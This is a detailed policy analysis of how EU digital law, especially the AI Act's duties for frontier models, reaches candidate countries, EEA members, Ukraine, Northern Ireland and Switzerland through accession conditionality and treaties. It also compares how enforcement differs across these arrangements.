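The American agreement with Malaysia does not provide for a dispute panel. Under Article 7.4, a government that thinks the other has broken a promise can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". In practice that means tariffs, and the United States can do far more damage with tariffs than Malaysia can.

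Companies and individuals can rarely sue under any of these agreements. Under Article 42 of the EU–Singapore agreement, only the parties have rights and obligations, so a developer could not rely on the source-code clause to resist an order from the AI Office. The agreement with South Korea has the same rule, and the American law implementing the USMCA bars private suits based on that agreement. A company has to persuade its government to bring a case or impose a tariff.

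Schrems could challenge the Commission's adequacy decisions because they were part of EU law, which individuals can contest through national courts. Adequacy is therefore much less secure for governments than a trade agreement, because one citizen can bring down an arrangement even if both sides are content with it.

### Where a frontier AI duty could fit

A digital trade agreement could include a duty on frontier AI with very little new drafting. The article on personal data in the EU–Singapore agreement already requires each side to have a law on the subject. A similar article could require each side to adopt or maintain a law that makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks before release.

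South Korea would be the easiest partner for the EU because both already have such duties in their laws. The promise would mainly stop either side from repealing them. Enforcement would be weak, because a panel could tell whether South Korea had the law but would struggle to judge whether its regulator understood the tests. Neither of the EU's agreements contains such an article, nor do the USMCA, the CPTPP or the American agreement with Malaysia.

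An equivalent of the adequacy decision would be stronger, because the EU could withdraw it on its own. For example, the EU might excuse a developer from some duties if an equally strict regulator supervised it at home, which would give foreign governments a reason to create such a regulator. The EU would first have to amend the AI Act. The United States matters most here because most of the leading developers are based there.

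The agreement with Malaysia carries one rule that affects frontier AI. Article 5.2 obliges Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", which include controls on the advanced chips used to train large models. The United States can change those controls without consulting Malaysia, which has agreed in advance to follow them. The controls restrict who can obtain the chips but impose no safety duty on a company that already has them.

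## Joining as a condition: how candidate countries take over rules they did not make

Unlike Malaysia, which bargained over a limited list of promises, a country that wants to join the EU must accept the whole acquis (the body of EU law), including every digital regulation, and can negotiate little except the timetable. Existing members make entry, and various benefits along the way, depend on whether the applicant adopts and applies their rules. Political scientists call this accession conditionality. The applicant can refuse and stay outside, so the conditions influence it only to the extent that its government wants to join.

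### How a country joins the EU

Any European state that respects the EU's values may apply. Since 1993 the EU has judged applicants by the "Copenhagen criteria", which are stable democratic institutions, a working market economy, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. **Candidate status.** The Commission gives its opinion on the application, and the leaders of the member states decide unanimously. Ukraine applied four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and became a candidate that June.
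2. **Screening.** Once the member states agree to open talks, Commission officials go through EU law with the candidate's officials and list what is missing. Ukraine and Moldova finished this stage in autumn 2025, according to the European Commission's *2025 Communication on EU enlargement policy* (2025).
3. **Opening the chapters.** The EU divides its law into 35 chapters and, since 2020, has grouped most of them into six clusters that it opens as blocks. Digital law is in chapter 10, part of the cluster on competitiveness. The "fundamentals" cluster, which includes the courts and fundamental rights, opens first and closes last.
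4. **Meeting benchmarks.** The EU sets conditions that the candidate must meet before a chapter can close, and sometimes before it can open. The chapters on the rule of law also have interim benchmarks.
5. **Provisional closure.** When the member states agree that the candidate has met the closing benchmarks, they close the chapter, but they can reopen it if the candidate slips back or EU law changes.
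6. **The accession treaty.** All the member states and the candidate sign and ratify a treaty, and the European Parliament must consent.

The member states decide unanimously at almost every stage, so one government can hold up a candidate that has done what the Commission asked. In November 2025 the Commission considered three of Ukraine's clusters ready to open, but Hungary's objections kept them closed.

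Each autumn the Commission publishes a report on every candidate, with a rating for each chapter and a list of next steps. In 2025 it rated Serbia "moderately prepared" on digital transformation and media. It told Serbia to bring its law closer to several EU acts, including the AI Act, according to Mondo's *2025 enlargement package in Brussels*.

The EU also pays for reforms. Its Growth Plan for the Western Balkans offers up to €6 billion in grants and loans between 2024 and 2027. Each government agrees a list of reform steps with deadlines, and the Commission releases the money for each step once it judges that step complete. Candidates can also receive some benefits of membership before they join. Ukraine and Moldova, for example, joined the EU's free-roaming area for mobile phones in January 2026. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, plans talks with candidates in early 2027 on further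 integration of this kind, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU candidate countries could integrate into bloc structures before accession* (2026). Kos presents this integration as a supplement to membership, not a replacement for it.

### The external incentives model

Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier developed the best-known explanation of when all this works, in a 2004 article on the countries of Central and Eastern Europe that were then about to join. Their external incentives model treats a government as a bargainer that wants to stay in power. It adopts an EU rule if the reward is worth more to it than the domestic cost of adopting the rule. Four things affect the result:

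- how clear the condition is;
- how large the reward is and how soon it comes;
- how credible the EU is, both when it promises to pay and when it threatens to withhold;
- how much adoption costs the government and anyone able to block it.

A simplified formula shows how these fit together. Let *V* be the value of membership to the government, *p* the chance that the EU admits the country if it adopts the rule, and *q* the chance that the EU admits it anyway. Let *d* be the weight that the government gives to a benefit one year away compared with the same benefit today, *n* the number of years until entry, and *A* the political cost of adoption. The government adopts the rule if:

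*V* × (*p* − *q*) × *dⁿ* > *A*

Suppose that *V* = 100, *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9. With entry two years away, the left side is about 57, so the government accepts a rule that costs it 30. With entry ten years away, the left side falls to about 24 and the government refuses the same rule. It would still adopt a rule that cost only 5. If the EU offered money worth 10 this year for adopting the rule that costs 30, the total would rise to 34 and the government would accept it.

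The model therefore predicts that when membership is distant, governments will adopt easy rules and put off difficult ones, unless the EU offers something sooner. Copying a text is usually easy. An independent regulator that can embarrass ministers is much harder for them to accept, so a candidate far from membership has reason to copy the text and weaken the regulator.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier tested the incentive model against two other explanations. Under social learning, a government adopts EU rules because it has come to think they are right. Under lesson-drawing, it adopts them because its own rules have failed and the EU's look better. Incentives best explained the adoption of most of the acquis. Once the offer of membership was credible, governments adopted even costly rules, though more slowly.

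Recent events in the Balkans mostly fit the model. Montenegro, the candidate closest to entry, had provisionally closed seven chapters by November 2025 and 21 a year later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*. The prospect of entry may have sped up its reforms, but reforming quickly also brings a country closer to entry.

The EU failed to keep its promise to North Macedonia. The country changed its name to satisfy Greece, but Bulgaria then blocked its accession talks. The EU now wants it to amend its constitution to mention its Bulgarian minority, which it has not done. Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026) notes that the country is nevertheless stepping up its reforms under the Growth Plan, which rewards reforms with money that does not depend on Bulgaria.

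Payments for reform have done less to advance digital law in Serbia. Serbia had 37 reform steps due by the end of 2025, eight of them digital, according to NCEU's *First Independent Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026). The Commission had already approved one of the eight. CEP's *First Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Reform Agenda* (2026) found that Serbia had achieved one of the other seven. Usually, a ministry had a bill almost ready but the government did not send it to parliament before the deadline. A broadband law, for example, got no further than public consultation. The government was facing mass protests and had other priorities, and the payment for any one step was too small to change them. The delays do not look like principled resistance to EU rules.

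### Regulations that a candidate cannot transpose

Most EU digital rules are regulations, which a candidate country cannot transpose as it would a directive. If it copies one into national law, it has to repeal the copy on the day of accession, when the regulation itself starts to apply there.

Krivokapić and Muftić recommend "functional alignment" instead. The candidate chooses the duties, procedures and institutions that it can use before accession and leaves the rest. Their choice depends mainly on who enforces the regulation and how soon the country will join:

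| Who enforces the regulation | Examples | Advice if accession is near | Advice if accession is distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authorities | GDPR, Data Governance Act | Put the substance into national law now | The same |
| National authorities and the Commission | AI Act, Digital Services Act | Pass stand-by acts and prepare the institutions | Find the gaps, set up institutions, then consider temporary national laws |
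| The Commission alone | Digital Markets Act, Foreign Subsidies Regulation | Do very little beyond preparing officials | Adjust existing national laws without copying the Commission's role |

Countries about to join normally use stand-by acts. Croatia, the last country to enter, passed many laws that took effect on its accession day in 2013. For the AI Act, a Montenegrin stand-by act could name the authorities that will supervise AI systems, set the penalties that the Act leaves to member states, and provide for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies test new products. Montenegro could hire and train officials beforehand. The stand-by act would not repeat the AI Act's duties for companies, because those would apply directly.

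Stand-by acts work badly for a country with no entry date. If Serbia passed only stand-by acts, its citizens might wait ten years for any protection, and the EU would probably have amended the underlying regulations by then. Krivokapić and Muftić therefore suggest temporary national laws for the parts that matter at home.

Ukraine and Moldova are harder to classify because their accession talks are moving fast but their institutions have limited capacity. The paper recommends that they adopt real national rules for urgent problems such as disinformation and prepare for the rest.

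The paper warns candidates against two kinds of false alignment: passing an EU-style law and never enforcing it, and using "alignment with Brussels" as cover for measures that serve other purposes. It recommends that a monitoring body catch such cases early, and that the EU bring the Western Balkans into its digital governance before accession through an agreement with each country.

### Why the duties for frontier models wait until accession

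The Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and Krivokapić and Muftić advise against duplicating its work. A candidate country should therefore not impose the duties on evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting before accession day, when those duties and supervision by the Commission's AI Office will both begin to apply there.

The advice makes practical sense. A regulator in Podgorica would need people who can judge a test for biological weapons risk, and even the AI Office struggles to hire enough of them. The regulator would also have little leverage over the developer, which could withdraw from a country of about 600,000 people and lose very little. The developer already tests the same model for the EU, so a Montenegrin evaluation might add nothing.

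But in the meantime, the candidate has no right to see the safety reports that developers send to the AI Office. If a model causes a serious incident in Belgrade, the developer has no duty under EU law to tell a Serbian authority. A developer could also release a model in Serbia before it is ready to do so in the EU. A candidate far from joining could fill some of these gaps with little effort by requiring developers to report local incidents and share documents they have already prepared for the EU. This would not repeat the AI Office's work, although a large developer might ignore the requirement.

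### Where six candidates stand

The Commission adopted its 2026 enlargement package on 4 November. It proposed one-year roadmaps for the four candidates that are furthest ahead.

| Country | Accession talks in November 2026 | Target for finishing talks |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 21 of 33 chapters provisionally closed | End of 2026 |
| Albania | All clusters open | End of 2027 |
| Moldova | Four of six clusters open | Early 2028 |
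| Ukraine | Four of six clusters open | End of 2028 |
| Serbia | No substantive progress in the past year | None in the package's roadmaps |
| North Macedonia | Waiting for a constitutional amendment | None in the package's roadmaps |

The Commission called Moldova's target ambitious but achievable, and told Ukraine it would have to speed up its reforms to meet its own target. According to Babel, Montenegro could sign its accession treaty in June 2027, 15 years after its talks began.

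**Serbia** has the most fully discussed AI law of the six, though in early October it was still a "working version", not an official draft. A state secretary at the science ministry said in August that parliament would adopt it by the end of the year, and Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* (in Serbian) reports that Growth Plan money depends on it. Pančevac's *Podrška inovaciji i zaštiti građana* (2026) says the law would create an AI agency and a register of high-risk systems, and require that a person be able to stop each system at any time. These features come from the AI Act's rules on AI systems. It is unclear whether the law will also impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the new agency would then have to enforce.

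Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia, a civil society organisation, told Vreme that the text looks almost copied from the AI Act until one reads the details. The government would appoint the agency's director and approve its budget. The text omits the roles that the Act gives to academics and civil society. This is roughly what the external incentives model predicts that a candidate far from membership will do, which is to copy the structure but leave out the parts that would constrain its government.

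Her main objection is that the law would not cover defence. The AI Act also excludes defence, because defence is mainly a matter for the member states. That reason does not apply to Serbia, whose parliament can regulate its own army, so copying the exclusion leaves a gap that nobody else will fill. But an EU member may leave the same gap, so the exclusion does not make Serbian law any less aligned with the EU's.

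Ukraine is due to finish its legal framework by the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether the framework will cover general-purpose models. Krivokapić and Muftić would advise leaving them out, which would also suit the ministry's gradual approach.

Montenegro provisionally closed the chapter on digital law in December 2024, four months after the AI Act entered into force and before any of its duties applied. The closure therefore cannot have been based on how Montenegro applied the Act, and its AI supervision will only be properly tested later. With accession this close, stand-by acts that take effect on joining are enough, and a national copy of the rules for frontier models would be pointless.

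Albania adopted a new data protection law in the year before the Commission's 2025 report. In mid-2025 it had no general AI law, though its government was using AI. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister for public procurement to Diella, a virtual assistant that reportedly runs on an OpenAI model. The AI Office can question OpenAI about the model's safety, but no Albanian authority has that power.

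**Moldova** and **North Macedonia** also had no general AI law in mid-2025. Moldova signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty sets principles for the use of AI but no separate duties for general-purpose models. Whether to pass a temporary national law is a more pressing question for North Macedonia than for any other candidate, as its entry is furthest from having a fixed date.

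Copying the EU's digital law does not by itself move a candidate closer to membership. When the EU's acting head of delegation in Belgrade presented the 2026 report on Serbia, he said its law was among the closest to the EU's of any candidate. Serbia had also met the technical conditions to open the cluster that includes digital law. But the talks were stalled because the rule of law had deteriorated, and he said technical alignment could not make up for democratic backsliding (Novosti, *Novi šef delegacije EU u Srbiji*, 2026, in Serbian).

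Serbian voters replaced the government on 25 October. The winning student movement promises independent courts and an end to corruption, but its foreign policy programme does not expressly commit it to EU membership, according to iDNES.cz's *Ukrajina musí zrychlit, jestli chce do EU* (in Czech). In the model's terms, the costs of reform have fallen because the new government wants many of the same reforms for its own reasons, but it is less certain how much it values membership.

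### Serbia's data protection law as a test

Serbia adopted its data protection act in November 2018 and began to apply it in August 2019. Serbia should be an easy case, because it already had an independent authority to enforce the act, the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection.

Serbia's data protection act copies the GDPR's duties but not its penalties. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Serbian maximum for a company is 2 million dinars, or about €17,000, which is negligible for a large company. For most breaches, the Commissioner must also ask a court to impose the fine.

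Serbia also left out the GDPR's recitals, so courts and companies have less help in interpreting the articles. The Commissioner has no seat on the board where EU authorities agree on common interpretations and coordinate cases, so it has had to resolve many questions alone.

Even so, the law has had some effect. Like the GDPR, which it copies, it requires certain foreign companies that handle the data of people in the country to appoint a local representative. In 2019 the SHARE Foundation, a campaign group, used this rule to press about 20 large technology companies to appoint representatives in Serbia, and Google did so in 2020. The threat of a €17,000 fine can hardly have been the main reason.

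The law has also constrained the government. It requires an impact assessment before a public body starts high-risk surveillance, and in 2019 the Commissioner found that the interior ministry's assessment for face-recognition cameras in Belgrade did not comply with the law. In 2021 and 2022, after public opposition, the government withdrew two bills that would have given the police a legal basis for such surveillance. The copied rule gave the Commissioner and the protesters grounds to object, although a parliamentary majority could still have changed the law.

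Serbia's parliament may soon change the country's data protection law. Mijatovic reports in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law* that the justice ministry published a new draft in July 2026, which expands the law from 102 articles to 175 and adds rules on AI, video surveillance and biometric identification. Toskić Cvetinović says the draft would restrict people's rights when someone processes their data for AI. In an EU member state, the GDPR would override such a restriction if the two conflicted. In Serbia a later law replaces the earlier one, and the EU can respond only through the accession talks and its funding.

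Serbia can copy an AI duty quickly and still make it cheap to ignore. A frontier developer would have little to fear from an AI law if the government controlled the agency enforcing it and the fines were similar in size to those in the data protection law. But experience with the data protection law suggests that a copied duty can be useful to courts, journalists and campaigners even when the regulator is weak.

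### Joining the WTO, the OECD and the CPTPP

Other international organisations also make newcomers accept existing rules, but they ask for much less than the EU does.

A country that joins the WTO must accept its main agreements as a package, including those on patents, copyright and technical barriers to trade. None of these agreements deals with AI safety. Existing members can demand extra promises in return for their consent. When China joined in 2001, it promised not to make approval of imports or foreign investment conditional on technology transfer, and to remove tariffs on a long list of computer and telecoms products.

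China's entry into the World Trade Organization is the standard example of lost leverage. For 15 years, the United States and other members could withhold consent. After China joined, they had a special review of its promises, held annually for eight years and a final time in the tenth, and the ordinary right to bring disputes. American officials have long complained that China continued to press foreign companies for technology by informal means that are hard to prove. Disputes can still succeed where the conduct is documented. In 2025, arbitrators largely sided with the EU against Chinese court orders that had stopped owners of telecoms patents from suing in other countries.

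The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, gives each applicant a roadmap for joining. Its expert committees review the applicant's laws, and the applicant must state whether it accepts each of the organisation's standards. These include the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, which call for AI that is safe, transparent and accountable. The principles are not legally binding and contain no specific tests for frontier models. Brazil and Argentina endorsed them in 2019 without being members, so this condition is easy to meet. After a country joins, the other members can review its performance and criticise it, but the OECD has no court and cannot impose fines.

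The CPTPP's requirements for digital law are more precise. An applicant must accept the agreement's existing rules, including those that protect cross-border data flows, restrict requirements to store data locally, and limit access to source code. It must also convince every member that it keeps its trade promises. The United Kingdom, which joined in December 2024, negotiated over market access but could not rewrite the rules. China applied in 2021, and its controls on data leaving the country are one of several obstacles to its entry. After a country joins, other members can enforce the rules through a dispute panel. These digital rules mostly limit what a government may demand of companies, so joining the CPTPP is more likely to restrict a national law on frontier AI than to require one.

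### What happens to EU leverage after entry

In 2008 Sedelmeier tested whether governments relax once they have joined the EU and the Commission can no longer refuse them entry. He found that in their first four years, almost all the new members from Central and Eastern Europe had a better record of complying with EU law than almost all the old ones. He suggested that pre-accession reforms had left the new members with officials who were good at processing EU legislation.

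That record largely measured whether states passed the required laws on time and avoided formal action by the Commission. In a 2008 study of social policy directives, Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib looked at what happened afterwards in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. They found that governments often dutifully wrote the directives into national law but weak courts and inspectors left them unenforced, a pattern they called a "world of dead letters".

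The EU's position is weakest on the rule of law. Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007 before finishing their court reforms, and the Commission monitored them under a special procedure until 2023. Hungary met the democratic conditions when it joined in 2004 but later backslid. The Commission wants future accession treaties to contain stronger safeguards against such backsliding. It raised the idea again in non-binding proposals in October 2026, according to The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026).

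Joining the EU strengthens the enforcement of digital regulations. The Commission can sue the new member before the Court of Justice, and the member's citizens can rely on the regulations in their own courts. The change is greatest for frontier AI because the main enforcer, the AI Office, already exists. From the day Montenegro joins, the AI Office will supervise the models sold there, and developers that already comply with the AI Act in the other 27 countries will have almost nothing to change. Montenegro will also gain a seat on the AI Board and the right to ask the AI Office for help when its authorities need information about a model.

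## Treaties that extend EU law without membership, and their supervisory bodies

Some countries have adopted parts of EU law by treaty without joining the EU, by choice or because membership was not on offer. These treaties contain similar promises but differ greatly in what happens when a government breaks them. Some allow a body above the government to find a breach and impose a consequence, while others leave the EU to argue, withhold a benefit or start a trade dispute.

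### The European Economic Area

The European Economic Area (EEA) is a single market that joins the EU's members to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These three countries belong to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and have applied EU rules on goods, services, capital and workers since the 1990s. A new EU regulation does not apply there automatically. It has to go through four stages:

1. The EU and the three governments decide whether the regulation concerns the single market and what changes it needs.
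2. The EEA Joint Committee, in which both sides sit, adopts a decision by consensus that adds the regulation to the EEA Agreement.
3. If a country's constitution requires its parliament to consent, the decision waits until parliament has done so.
4. Each country makes the regulation part of its national law. Norway usually passes a short act stating that the regulation's text applies as Norwegian law.

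Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can refuse an EU regulation, but the EEA Agreement then provides for suspending the part of the single market that the regulation affects. Such a suspension has apparently never happened, partly because the threat of it keeps all sides talking.

The EFTA Surveillance Authority, in Brussels, does for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway roughly what the Commission does for EU members. It investigates complaints and can take a government to the EFTA Court in Luxembourg. The court's judgments bind the government, but unlike the EU's Court of Justice, the EFTA Court cannot fine a state. The Authority can fine companies for breaking competition law. In 2020 it fined the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor about €112 million, and the EFTA Court upheld the decision.

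The EFTA Court generally follows the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU rules. A Norwegian judge may ask it for an opinion, but does not have to ask and is not bound by the answer. National courts under the EFTA Court therefore have more freedom than those in the EU.

These bodies supervise only the EFTA side. In November 2025 the Commission restricted imports of ferro-alloys, metals used in steelmaking, including imports from Norway and Iceland. According to minutes of the EEA Council (2026), Iceland's foreign minister protested that EFTA companies follow the same rules as their EU competitors. She could ask for talks, but the EFTA Surveillance Authority has no power over the Commission.

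### How the crypto-asset rules move EU powers to the Authority

Many newer EU regulations let an EU body supervise companies directly. This is a problem for Norway because its constitution lets parliament transfer powers only to international organisations that Norway belongs to. Norway takes part in the EFTA Surveillance Authority but does not belong to the EU.

The EEA's solution is for the EU body to draft decisions and the Authority to adopt them. The EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets, known as MiCA, shows how this works. In the EU, the European Banking Authority (EBA) supervises companies that issue "significant" tokens, a category for the largest and most widely used ones. The draft Joint Committee decision in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2024) provides a different procedure for a company based in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein:

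- The EBA drafts a decision that classifies the token as significant, and the company and the authorities concerned have 20 working days to comment.
- The EFTA Surveillance Authority adopts the final decision on the basis of the EBA's draft.
- The Authority can then investigate the company, inspect its offices and fine it. EBA officials may take part in the investigations and inspections.
- The company can challenge the Authority's decisions only at the EFTA Court.

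The Authority signs the decision and defends it in court, but most of the expertise remains with the EBA. Three small countries therefore don't have to build a second team of crypto specialists, but the Authority relies on the EBA's analysis for decisions it is legally responsible for.

In February 2026 the EEA Joint Committee added technical standards made under MiCA to the EEA Agreement, which suggests that MiCA itself was already part of it.

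### The AI Act has not yet reached Norway

In March 2025 Norway planned to have its own AI act in force by late summer 2026. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) quoted the minister, Karianne Tung, as saying Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". The government published a draft in June 2025 and received almost 150 responses, but missed the target.

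By August 2026 the Joint Committee had still not incorporated the AI Act. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) (in Norwegian) reported that Tung hoped to send parliament a bill in spring 2027, depending on the negotiations with the EU. The Norwegian law firm BAHR thought the law was unlikely to take effect before mid-2027. Teige's *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026) reported that on 30 October the government opened a consultation on the EU's July amendments to the Act. The consultation does not change Norwegian law.

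Even a Joint Committee decision would not bring the Act into force at once. In a note on the legal website Europalov, the ministry expects that parliament would first have to approve the decision, as a constitutional requirement.

Until then, Norway is a third country under the AI Act. BAHR's *The EU AI Act* warns Norwegian asset managers that they can fall under the Act's output clause, for example by using an AI system to make an investment decision for an EU fund. The Act's scope clause thus reaches some Norwegian companies before the EEA Agreement extends the Act to Norway, but only for their business with the EU.

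Norway can still pass AI laws of its own. In March 2026 its parliament banned the use of AI to make or spread sexual images of people without their consent. The member of parliament behind the ban said international rules were developing too slowly, according to RMF24's *Norwedzy mówią "dość" krzywdzącym treściom AI. Jest nowe prawo* (in Polish). The EU adopted its own ban on such AI systems in July.

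### Who would supervise frontier models in the EEA?

Norway has chosen its communications authority, Nkom, to coordinate the supervision of AI systems. It is less clear who would hold the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Nkom told the ministry that national supervision might affect these models indirectly. Norway's labour and welfare agency, Nav, wrote in its response, *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), that it was unclear how supervision and penalties would work for models made in Norway.

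The MiCA decision divides companies by where they are based, as does the Council of the European Union's *Draft Decision of the EEA Joint Committee amending Annex XI* (2025), which concerns online child abuse material. Under that draft, messaging services registered in the three EFTA countries report to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which passes the information to the Commission.

If the EEA divided AI developers in the same way, the AI Office would draft decisions about a developer in Oslo and the Authority would adopt them. The Commission would still supervise OpenAI and Anthropic. The Authority would have little to do, since none of the leading frontier developers is based in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

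If the Commission ordered an American developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, Norway would probably want the order to cover its territory too. Norway is not an EU member, so how the order would apply there is an open question. The EFTA Surveillance Authority could adopt a parallel order for the three EFTA countries in the EEA if the EEA Joint Committee gave it that power.

### Years behind the EU

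A rule can apply in the EU for years before it binds the EEA's non-EU members. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) counted 595 EU acts waiting for incorporation on 8 April 2026. Of these, 214 had reached their EU compliance date less than six months earlier. Separately, 26 Joint Committee decisions had waited more than six months for constitutional approval. In November 2025, the Commission counted 53 unincorporated acts from before 2021.

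Digital laws have been among the slow ones to be incorporated. The EU's Data Governance Act, which sets rules for sharing data, has applied in the EU since September 2023, but the Joint Committee incorporated it only in late 2025. The Committee took more than four years to incorporate a 2021 regulation that temporarily let messaging services scan for child abuse material despite EU privacy rules. By then, the regulation was due to expire within a few months.

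The EEA Joint Committee can act much faster. The GDPR took effect in the three countries in July 2018, less than two months after it began to apply in the EU. The Commission renewed one of its adequacy decisions for the United Kingdom on 19 December 2025, and the committee incorporated the renewal on 30 April 2026. In both cases, everyone involved had a reason to act quickly because a long gap could have disrupted transfers of personal data.

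Norway's delay on the AI Act has spared it from passing a law that it would have had to change almost immediately, because the EU has since amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. However, in November 2025 an official from the EU's diplomatic service told the EEA Council that the EFTA countries should not wait until the EU had finished simplifying its laws.

A wait until mid-2027 would put Norway about two years behind the EU on frontier models, since the EU's duties for those models began to apply in August 2025. In the meantime Norway, like a candidate country, has no right to see the safety reports that developers send to the AI Office.

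### The Energy Community

The Energy Community extends EU energy law to nine countries, including Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and Serbia. Its founding treaty has applied since 2006 and covers electricity, gas and some environmental rules. The Community has its own investigator but no court.

The Secretariat in Vienna investigates possible breaches. For example, if a company complains that Serbia has not opened its gas network to competitors as EU law requires, the Secretariat can examine the complaint and ask the Serbian government to explain. If the explanation is inadequate, the Secretariat can bring the case before the Ministerial Council after a committee of independent lawyers has given its opinion.

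The Ministerial Council consists of representatives of the EU and the participating governments, so ministers judge one another. It can declare that a country has broken the treaty and, if the breach is serious and persistent, suspend some of its rights, such as its right to vote. It did this to Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2015 because the country had not adopted the required gas legislation. The Council cannot fine governments or energy companies.

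The Energy Community's institutions must interpret rules taken from EU law in line with the Court of Justice's decisions. If the Court has not ruled on a point, the Ministerial Council gives guidance. A Serbian judge cannot refer a question to either body and has to decide alone what the rule means.

The treaty's own sanctions are weak, but the Secretariat's investigations are still useful. They prevent a government from claiming that a breach went unnoticed, and the Commission can use the findings when it decides whether to release money or advance accession talks.

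### The EU's agreement with Ukraine

The EU signed its Association Agreement with Ukraine in 2014, eight years before Ukraine became a candidate for membership. *Pathways to Gradual Integration* (Zeneli and Smolica, 2026) contrasts it with the EU's older agreements with the Western Balkans. The older agreements require a country only to "endeavour to ensure" that its laws become compatible with the EU's. Ukraine's agreement lists particular EU laws in its annexes, sets deadlines for adopting them, and requires Ukraine to keep up with later changes.

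The annexes to the EU-Ukraine Association Agreement were drawn up in 2014, ten years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The agreement would create a specific duty for Ukraine to adopt the Act only if the EU and Ukraine added it to the annexes through their joint bodies.

No independent authority supervises Ukraine under the agreement. The Commission monitors its progress, and the joint bodies discuss any problems. If the EU believes Ukraine has broken one of the agreement's trade promises, it can request arbitration. Suppose the two sides disagree about whether a Ukrainian telecoms law correctly follows an EU directive listed in the annexes:

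1. They hold consultations.
2. If these fail, a panel of three arbitrators hears the case.
3. Under Article 322, the panel may not decide for itself what the directive means. It must ask the Court of Justice, and the answer binds it.
4. The panel applies that answer and decides whether Ukraine has kept its promise.
5. If Ukraine loses and does not comply, the EU can suspend trade benefits of similar value.

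Article 322 reflects a position that the Court of Justice took in 1991, when it rejected plans for a joint EEA court, objecting that such a court could determine what EU law meant for the EU itself. The negotiators replaced the joint court with the EFTA Court, which covers only the EFTA countries.

Critics can object that the EU's own court decides the key question in a dispute with Ukraine. The EU can reply that Ukraine promised to adopt EU law, and that the promise would mean little if the same directive meant one thing in Poland and another in Ukraine. Both points are fair. The arbitrators still decide what Ukraine did and whether it complied, so Ukraine can win even after the Court has interpreted the directive.

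Arbitration has been rare, and no panel appears to have referred a question to the Court of Justice under Article 322 so far. In 2020 a panel ruled against a Ukrainian ban on exporting unprocessed wood, but that dispute did not require a reference.

The EU can influence Ukraine more easily by offering benefits in return for compliance. For example, it let Ukraine into its free-roaming area once Ukraine had adopted the relevant telecoms rules.

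### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom but still follows many EU rules on goods, so that trucks can cross the Irish border without checks. The Windsor Framework, a 2023 revision of the post-Brexit arrangements, lists the EU laws that apply.

UK authorities apply the EU laws listed in the Windsor Framework, but the Commission can take the UK to the Court of Justice if they fail to, and the Court can ultimately impose a fine. Judges in Northern Ireland can refer questions to the Court, and people can rely on these laws in Northern Ireland's courts much as they could in a member state. For the rules it covers, the Framework therefore provides stronger enforcement than the EEA does.

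A small part of the AI Act already applies in Northern Ireland. Under Article 13(3) of the Framework, EU amendments to a listed law normally apply there too. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which contains a Commission draft, states that Articles 103 to 107 and 109 of the AI Act apply for this reason. These articles amend EU laws on tractors, motorcycles, cars, ships' equipment and railways. When the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components in these products, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. The six articles impose no duties on developers of general-purpose models.

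In March 2025 the Commission proposed adding most of the remaining articles to the Framework, as far as they concern products. Adding them requires a joint committee decision, to which the UK must agree. UK law normally also requires cross-community support in the Northern Ireland Assembly before British ministers may consent. If the EU and the UK cannot agree, the EU may take "appropriate remedial measures". The outcome of the proposal is unclear, so only the six amending articles can safely be said to apply.

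Even if the proposal succeeded, it might have little effect on frontier models. The draft covers conditions for placing products on the market, and for putting them into service where the free movement of products is concerned. An AI system inside a medical scanner would fit that description well. A chatbot that someone in Belfast uses through a website looks more like a service, so the case for applying the Act's model rules to it would be much weaker.

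### Switzerland

Swiss voters rejected the EEA in 1992, and Switzerland has since made separate agreements with the EU on subjects such as aviation, free movement of people and product testing. Joint committees manage most of them, and no common court settles disputes. In 2021, after Switzerland abandoned talks on a broader agreement, the EU declined to update the part of the product-testing agreement that covered medical devices, although no court had found that Switzerland had broken a rule. Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the EU's requirements for third-country companies.

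Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package in December 2024. The Swiss parliament would need to approve it, and voters could still reject it in a referendum. Under the package, Switzerland would update the rules in several single-market agreements as EU law changed. An arbitration tribunal would settle disputes and, as under Ukraine's agreement, would ask the Court of Justice to interpret EU law when necessary. If Switzerland lost a dispute and did not comply, the EU could take proportionate countermeasures, and the tribunal could review whether they were proportionate.

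The package does not require Switzerland to adopt the AI Act. The Swiss government is adapting its existing laws to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, mostly sector by sector, and planned to have a draft for consultation by the end of 2026. The AI Act could still matter for Swiss machines that contain AI, because the EU accepts Swiss product certificates only where it considers the two sides' rules equivalent. This would not extend the EU's rules to frontier models in Switzerland.

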